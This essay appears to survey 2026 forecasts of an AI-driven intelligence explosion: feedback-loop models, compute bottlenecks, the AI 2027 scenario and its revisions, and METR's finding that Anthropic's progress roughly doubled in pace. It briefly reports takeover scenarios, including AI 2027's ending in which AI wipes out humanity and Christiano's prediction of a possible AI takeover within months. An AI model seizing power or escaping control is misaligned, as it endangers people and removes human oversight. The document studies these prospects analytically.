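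METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so the capability figure may be too high. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, which could easily matter more than any variation within his ranges.

### How much progress might fit into a year

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy simulates the whole transition to AI that can do all cognitive tasks. In the model, better software makes existing chips more valuable, which funds more research and lets AI take over more tasks. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives the model's median time for AI to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them as 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Most of this period comes before a takeoff as defined here, because an AI that can do only 20% of the tasks is far from human level.

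Davidson and Houlden start later, when AI can already do all of AI research. In their model, three things determine what happens next:

- how much faster research becomes when AI takes over
- the value of r from then on
- how far software is from its limits.

The initial speed-up can matter more than r. Suppose software efficiency used to double every eight months, and automation makes research ten times as fast. The next doubling takes about 24 days. Even if r is only 0.7 and b is 1, the first five doublings take a little over six months, instead of more than three years at the old pace. So the loop can produce several years' worth of software progress in one year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

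A limit on software efficiency restricts how much growth can accelerate. If r is 1.2 and software can become at most 1,000 times more efficient, the growth rate will have risen only fourfold when software reaches that limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They define a year of progress by the recent rate from software and chips combined, but assume that only software improves during the explosion. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, during which METR's time horizon rose from under four minutes to at least 16 hours.

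Another jump of that size within a year might not produce AI far beyond every human, but ten years of progress in one year probably would, so the 20% figure is closer to a forecast of a vertical takeoff. Both figures assume that AI has fully automated AI research, and both depend partly on guesses about the inputs. The AI Futures Project builds its simulation on the same kind of equation, so its results are subject to the same uncertainty about r.

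### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to all these models is that research requires experiments as well as thought. A company that suddenly has a million AI researchers, but no more chips than before, can't test a million ideas.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, more thought is useless without more computing power, and vice versa. If σ is above 1, enough thought can make up for any shortage of computing power. The table shows how much research output rises if thought and computing power matter equally at first and only the amount of thought increases.

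| σ | 10 times as much thought | 1,000 times as much thought |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on what additional thought can achieve. The ceiling is a factor of 2 when σ is 0.5, but 512 when σ is 0.9. A σ below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a large speed-up, although it would eventually stop the loop unless computing power grew too.

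In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and computing power as the relative cost of the two changed. In their baseline model, thought and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. In their alternative model, σ is about 0, meaning that one can barely substitute for the other.

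The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Testing an idea on an AI system near the size of the best current ones takes more computing power each year, so a company can have many more chips and still run few such tests. If progress depends on those tests, computing power is much scarcer than the number of chips suggests. Whitfill and Wu's data on wages and research computing are too limited to show which of the two models is right.

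In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on model size. Earlier work had suggested that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when they tested well-known improvements on small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help large models more. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

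This weakens the case for an explosion in two ways. A company can't reliably find such improvements with small experiments, because the benefit appears only at scale. And some past efficiency gains had an effect only because computing power was growing, so estimates of r that credit them to research alone are too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability stops rising, however good the research is, once algorithms outpace the computing power available for training.

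Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. This is a good answer if researchers need tests that reach a given level of performance, but a weaker one if they need tests as large as the chips allow, because better algorithms don't give them more chips.

Better researchers can also choose better experiments. According to The Decoder, each 1% gain in the small-language-model contest took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on failed ideas. AI that could predict which ideas would fail would save computing power as well as time. But nobody knows how much waste better judgement could remove, and even perfect judgement wouldn't eliminate the need for experiments.

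Training also causes delay, since making a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think AI could get around this too. For example, a company could use each gain in efficiency to finish training sooner instead of making the model larger.

If experiments turn out to be the limit, AI research would still progress at roughly the pace that new chips allow. That would be fast, since the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but software alone could not cause an explosion.

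### Two calculations from September 2026

Two analyses published in September 2026 concluded that the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Ramez Naam made the stronger claim. According to Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to keep going without outside help, let alone run away. His reasons, as Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises them, are these:

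- Data from OpenAI show AI automating only short pieces of research.
- Each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power.
- There was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

Tom Cunningham and his eight co-authors, mostly academic economists, reached a milder conclusion by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r and which they put at about 1. The second is how much a model's capability rises when its software becomes more efficient, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is how much each point adds to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% a point.

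To see whether AI meets this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of that period. By the end, staff at Anthropic estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded.

On these figures, the loop needs to strengthen by a factor of less than 2, not 5 to 10. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably much too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. If those figures applied to AI researchers, the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of about 3.5 to 7, close to Naam's range. Most of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from how much one trusts people's estimates of their own productivity.

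A gain in people's productivity also produces a smaller gain in total research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the gain went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, that would be about 17% a point, above the threshold, even though the average was still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they claim only that feedback is "not currently strong enough". In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

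Later evidence weakens Naam's argument more. In a November report on Anthropic, METR found that progress there had sped up in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If METR is right, Naam's claim of no acceleration was wrong for at least one leading company. But METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own capabilities index, while Epoch's public index has risen at a steady rate since 2024. Naam's point about short pieces of research came from a different company, so the report doesn't refute it.

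An acceleration caused by AI also doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. Research speeds up when AI starts to help, even if r is well below 1. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on what would happen if the number of people and chips stopped growing. METR's report is evidence about how much AI adds to research effort, but it has little bearing on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Naam's multiple is now doubtful, and the result from Cunningham and colleagues may already be out of date, but nobody has shown that the loop has crossed the threshold.

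The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Smith reports that they found that AI progress was speeding up but each unit of progress cost more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but as with chips, how much less likely depends on how much harder the ideas are getting to find.

### A spurt that runs out

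AI could also speed up some parts of research but not others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that does research to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, and further progress depends on whether it can reach higher.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. While the cost was falling, observers would see rapid progress and could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

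Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making programs run faster. It may help much less in finding new model designs, which take many resources to test. AI could therefore become far better at mathematics and code while improving slowly at everything else.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, is more optimistic about what AI can achieve. He argues that AI research is similar to mathematics, where AI has just become very good, because both reward great persistence in trying known ideas. He notes that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. If AI research follows the same path, poor results this year are a weak basis for predicting next year's. The comparison is weaker where experiments are expensive.

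### Sudden or continuous takeoff

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" that would take weeks or hours, not years or decades. He argued that evolution built the human brain and the brain produced science, but science didn't redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would use its improved thinking to improve itself further. He also expected uneven gains, so a long slow stretch could end when the AI reached a region full of easy improvements.

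Robin Hanson objected mainly to the claim that takeoff would be local, with one project outgrowing the rest of the world. In his debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in a book, he argued that this would be hard because useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and teams copy, sell and trade them.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual change. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one slightly worse at it, and companies will already be using that one. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Even the four-year doubling would be faster than any growth in history.

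Yudkowsky's side often points to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change in the brain led to an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could leave large gains unused for a long time. AI companies, he argued, are looking for those gains and would try to take them early.

The equation above assumes smooth growth, so it can't settle this. But it does show that even smooth growth may give little warning. With b equal to 1, the fifth doubling takes 15% longer than the first if r is 0.95, and 13% less time if r is 1.05. Nobody could tell from such a difference in real data which loop would fade and which would explode.

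A steady rise in automation can also speed up research suddenly. Suppose research consists of many steps that each take a person the same time, and AI does its share of them almost instantly. If AI does half the steps, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. On Tadepalli's figures, the share left to people would fall from 10% to 1% in about two and a half doublings of the time horizon, or eleven months at the pace he uses. Shortages of computing power would limit the final speed-up, but most of it would still come at the end.

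So far, the evidence favours Christiano on how AI research becomes automated. AI began speeding up research well before it could do the job alone, several companies have similar systems, and broad measures of capability have moved without large jumps. But he doesn't expect a slow takeoff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.

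## AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit case for a takeoff this decade. Since April 2025 its members have published a story about how one might happen, a simulation that estimates when the main steps would occur, and four revisions of those dates. The revisions first moved the dates years later, then earlier.

### The scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. The published version has two endings. In one, the company slows down and some people stay in control. In the other, it keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

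| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---:|
| Early 2026 | Much of the routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Research engineering, about as well as top human experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | All coding, better than any human (a "superhuman coder") | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of the research, with few people still able to contribute | 10 times |
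| September 2027 | All AI research, better than any human | 50 times |

These multipliers cover only progress in algorithms, not growth in computing power. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which AI 2027 considers equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Superintelligence arrives before the end of the year, about nine months after the superhuman coder, which makes the takeoff nearly vertical.

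The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that quickly. Some contributors disagreed with the dates. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied forecasts for the project, and its staff set out their objections in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025).

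### How the simulation works

The current simulation, the AI Futures Model, dates from December 2025. It tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the research that makes software efficient. The simulation has three stages:

- **Coding.** The modellers extend METR's time horizon and choose the length at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. That gives a first date for an Automated Coder. The date moves earlier as AI speeds up research, and later if growth in chips, money or staff slows.
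- **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a month. Faster coding doesn't change that number, but better taste means that each experiment teaches more. When AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, the simulation has reached a Superhuman AI Researcher.
- **The loop.** Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste again, while new ideas get harder to find. As with the condition r > 1, the loop speeds up by itself only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

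With Lifland's median inputs for December 2025, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, so the feedback loop fades. The doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence because the supply of chips keeps growing.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Past time horizons and growth in computing power have been measured, though noisily, but nobody has measured the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo first required an 80% horizon of three years of human work, then cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Estimates of how fast AI acquires research taste were also mostly judgement, but some evidence is now appearing. In early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts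 on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate slightly in response to the group's work.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times more a programmer gets done with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

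U − 1 = (U0 − 1) · 2^(t/d)

U0 is the uplift now, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well:

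| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of Automated Coder |
|---:|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thought too low | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own estimates in April 2026 | September 2027 |

All three rows use Kokotajlo's other two numbers. His five-month doubling time is a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because one unusually strong model accounted for much of the rise, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower. The full simulation gives earlier dates than this formula because it lets the growth of uplift accelerate.

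### titotal's critique

In 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal concluded that much of the original *AI 2027* model's result came from the shape of one curve. In the most important version of that curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve, like any hyperbola, reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total.

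The starting level then has little effect on the timing. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) from three starting levels, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 seconds | 85 months | 39 months |
| 1 millisecond | 147 months | 44 months |

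In the forecast, an AI that could do only a millisecond's worth of human work would reach the goal just ten months after one that could do 15 minutes' worth, which is implausible for real systems. Since making today's AI almost a million times worse barely changes the forecast date, the date depends little on what today's AI can do. titotal also argued that neither theory nor METR's data justified such a strong assumption.

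The AI 2027 team replied that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential curve never does. This is a reasonable argument about the endpoint, but it doesn't establish when the doublings start to get shorter or by how much. Ord also points out that an infinite horizon may mean less than it seems to.

The original model also allowed for ordinary exponential growth. With its other inputs at their median values, it gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The December 2025 model lets users choose either shape, and the choice still matters a great deal. When Kokotajlo switched to an exponential, his forecast for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024.

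By August 2026 the authors had accepted much of the criticism in practice. They listed two "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people strongly disagree about the shape of the curve. They now give most weight to coding uplift because the shape matters less there. But current uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, which makes the forecast's starting point uncertain.

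### How the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029, for an Automated Coder | Mid-2032, for an Automated Coder | A rebuilt model, with less early help from AI and slower growth in inputs |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6; strong sales of coding agents |
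| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

The last row uses a different milestone, so the November revision is larger than it looks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, yet Lifland now expects one about two years before the date he gave in August for an Automated Coder.

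The December 2025 revision moved the model's median for a superhuman coder by three to five years, depending on which version of the old model you compare it with. The authors broke down the five-year figure:

- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had wrongly assumed that software doesn't get harder to improve, and it also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems helped.
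- About one year came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit. The old model had counted only labour.
- About one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time horizon.

So most of the delay came from correcting the model, and very little from AI progress falling short of expectations. The forecasters' views moved less than the model's results because Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028 when his own was 2030.

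Newspapers overstated how much the AI 2027 authors had changed their forecast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a "doom timeline" that had slipped by about three years. In a clarification reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the authors complained that several papers had compared the old most likely year with the new median. Kokotajlo explained in a post quoted by The Independent that his group had expected dates later than 2027 from the start and had now pushed them back slightly further.

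In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. METR had released its revised set of tasks, and new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected even earlier dates.

They described the August change as small. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue had all given him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and they admitted that they might have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. Their ranges remained very wide. Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, gave a range from January 2027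 to January 2050.

The August post also specified that all forecasts from then on assume development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and the forecasters had not all assumed the same thing. Dates from before and after August may therefore differ partly because the assumption changed.

### Grading the story against events

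AI 2027 is detailed enough to be checked as its dates pass. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside review, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted would happen by August 2025 had happened by the end of September.

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario by comparing how fast various measures have moved with how fast they move in the scenario. In early 2026 it put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, meaning the world took 20 months to get as far as the scenario does in 13. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures you include and how you combine them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which moved the Automated Coder's arrival to mid-2027.

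The individual measures varied widely around the average. Second Thoughts pointed out that in the 65% grading, uplift had reached only 17% of the prediction, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled up the overall figure. Revenue was at 80%, and an AI 2027 author replied that it had since passed the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up research, which had by far the lowest grade.

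The grades also aren't fully comparable with each other, because in August the authors dropped some predictions that had already come due and revised their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the story began. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports mixed results for the story's events. The section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. In the mid-year section, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which hadn't happened as far as the authors knew. Chinese models are six months behind OpenBrain's in the story, while the real gap is about four months by one measure. The biggest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to track it.

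Naam is much harsher. AI 2027 was published with a chart projecting that AI would by now be doing tasks that take people months. From OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, he concludes that the chart overestimates the length of the tasks AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100, and that at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. AI 2027 had warned that real-world tasks would be harder than test tasks, but a factor of 100 is nearly seven doublings of task length. If Naam is right, the scenario has predicted sales and test scores much better than AI's progress on the work that is supposed to start the takeoff.

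### The November revision

On 10 November 2026 the group announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every author expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their most important reason was a METR report published five days before the announcement.

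METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with roughly 80% of the speed-up due to AI. The forecasters converted this into a pace of 1.7 times normal due to AI alone. METR's more exact estimate of 1.9 times normal gives the same figure, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. METR would not have been surprised by any total pace from 1.3 to 3 times normal, which by the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6 for AI alone.

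A pace of 1.7 requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Karthik Tadepalli used a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to calculate that AI would have to make researchers work about seven times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.6.

Lifland and colleagues put this level of acceleration "5 months ahead" of *AI 2027*, so OpenBrain reaches it in the story around April 2027, a month after it gets a superhuman coder. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's staff were still working alongside their AI, so the company was ahead of the story in research speed but not obviously in what its AI could do alone. This measure of acceleration had recently received the worst grade, so either AI's contribution to research grew enormously within a few months or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

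The result surprised the forecasters too. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, gave a pace of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
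| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can cause an explosion | During 2027 |
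| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These six pieces of evidence are not independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's figures. Davidson's model assumes the explosion that is in dispute. The first three leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they would give earlier dates if the loop is already working.

The last method gives the earliest date and is the least convincing. The forecasters discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate and looked at what happened next in the rest. This makes sense if the model is sound and only its inputs were unlikely. But when something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model itself may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs are a poor guide to the future. The forecasters looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.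 When they kept only the runs with a pace of both 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the dates were later.

### Reactions to the revision

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but objects to what the forecasters infer from it. His best argument is that METR's report should not change the minds of people who expect a long delay between a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that outperforms experts at everything. These people usually think AI will lack data in fields outside AI research, and METR studied only AI research. The argument weakens the case for a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, but it doesn't affect the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

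He also suspects that part of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. A company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. If that happened at Anthropic, everything else, including AI, would account for a factor of about 1.5.

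Tadepalli doubts the uplift figures as well. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. He thinks few people there would agree to that. He had at first endorsed METR's findings, before working through what they implied.

Mowshowitz's view is closer to the forecasters'. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have revised their dates months before they did, since AI companies had already been describing this kind of acceleration.

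Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". The same article found that most people in AI safety still expected the extreme dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

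### Responsive or fragile?

The 2026 revisions look like forecasting done properly. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed in advance what would change his mind. He would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends held or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He also planned to redo his estimates once he had reliable data on uplift, which could move them either way. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely to slow within a year or two. They continued, and he moved his dates earlier, even though the previous revision had brought months of headlines about delay.

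The December 2025 revision is less reassuring because it showed that the original model depended on a mistake nobody on the team had noticed, and correcting it moved the forecast by years. The model may well contain other mistakes as large. The largest correction also lowered the model's estimate of how much AI helps researchers before full automation, an effect METR now estimates to be large. The correction was right to assume that software gets harder to improve, but the new model may overcorrect.

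The November revision was in the right direction, but it was a large change to base on one report. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. His chance of the more difficult Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 was therefore probably no more than about 20%. Raising that to more than half requires evidence at least four times as likely if that AI is coming in 2027 as if it isn't. METR's estimate could be that strong if the true pace is near 1.7. If the pace is near 1.2, the bottom of the range, it is close to what Greenblatt had already expected and should hardly change the date.

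Lifland's range in August covered more than forty years, so the median can jump by two or three years without contradiction. The median alone therefore gives little information. The change in the chance of an early arrival is more informative, and that chance has risen in every revision since December 2025.

The group's central forecast will have failed if companies keep developing AI at full speed and no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the start of 2028. A serious slowdown would leave the forecast untested.

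## Measurements inside the AI companies

The November forecasts rested mainly on one study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before it appeared, outsiders judging whether AI was speeding up AI research had to rely on public test scores and company staff's accounts of their own productivity. Anthropic let METR look at the data behind both.

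### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's summary, quoted by Zvi, says they saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, records of how much algorithms had improved, headcounts, the amount of code produced, and spending on AI agents over time. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information.

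Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic could cut any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the cuts and list the kinds of evidence removed, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

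### A steeper line

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores therefore rose about as much in the last year as in the two years before it.

The interval does not account for other ways of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a pace of about twice the old one for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They would not have expected this result in advance. METR reasoned that a marked speed-up would probably require remarkable growth in some other input, because ideas get harder to find and AI companies depend on growing computing power.

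Much of the case depends on models that nobody outside the companies can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, before METR added data from new unreleased models.

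Zvi points out that, from public models alone, you could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. In the first year, a one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting speedup. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds 13 more, that year's total is 28 points, almost 1.9 times normal, but the next year's is 15 again. The internal models' scores kept climbing after the jump, which makes this explanation much less likely.

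The ratio also depends on the earlier period, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter higher than the recorded one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

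Some of the acceleration could also come from Anthropic catching up. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised this possibility when Mythos Preview's high score first suggested a change of pace, since Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index. If the best score among a company's competitors rises by 15 points in a year, and the company goes from 6 points behind that score to 6 points ahead, it gains 27 points, or 1.8 times its competitors' rate, without any change in their pace. This might partly explain why Epoch's public index has risen steadily while Anthropic's line has bent upwards. Comparing one company's unreleased models with everyone else's released ones would have a similar effect.

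The headline figure could also understate the latest pace. If the pace rose smoothly over the year from 1 to 2.8 times normal, it would still average 1.9, but by October Anthropic would be moving much faster than that. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further. This matters because a pace that keeps doubling leads to a vertical takeoff, whereas a single doubling brings dates forward by a limited amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year of scores after the bend is too little to tell whether it is compounding.

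### How METR got from "faster" to "because of AI"

The simplest explanation for faster progress would be more computing power. Anthropic did use more, but its use was already growing every year, so this would explain the faster progress only if that growth had sped up.

On an index like this, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points, so compute that grows by a constant factor every year produces a straight line. Suppose compute had been tripling every year and accounted for half of the index's rise. For compute alone to double the index's slope, it would have to contribute three times as many points a year as before, which means growing 27-fold a year instead of threefold. METR had Anthropic's training figures and is confident that a change in compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

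This does not cover the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more of it, which could still explain part of the speed-up.

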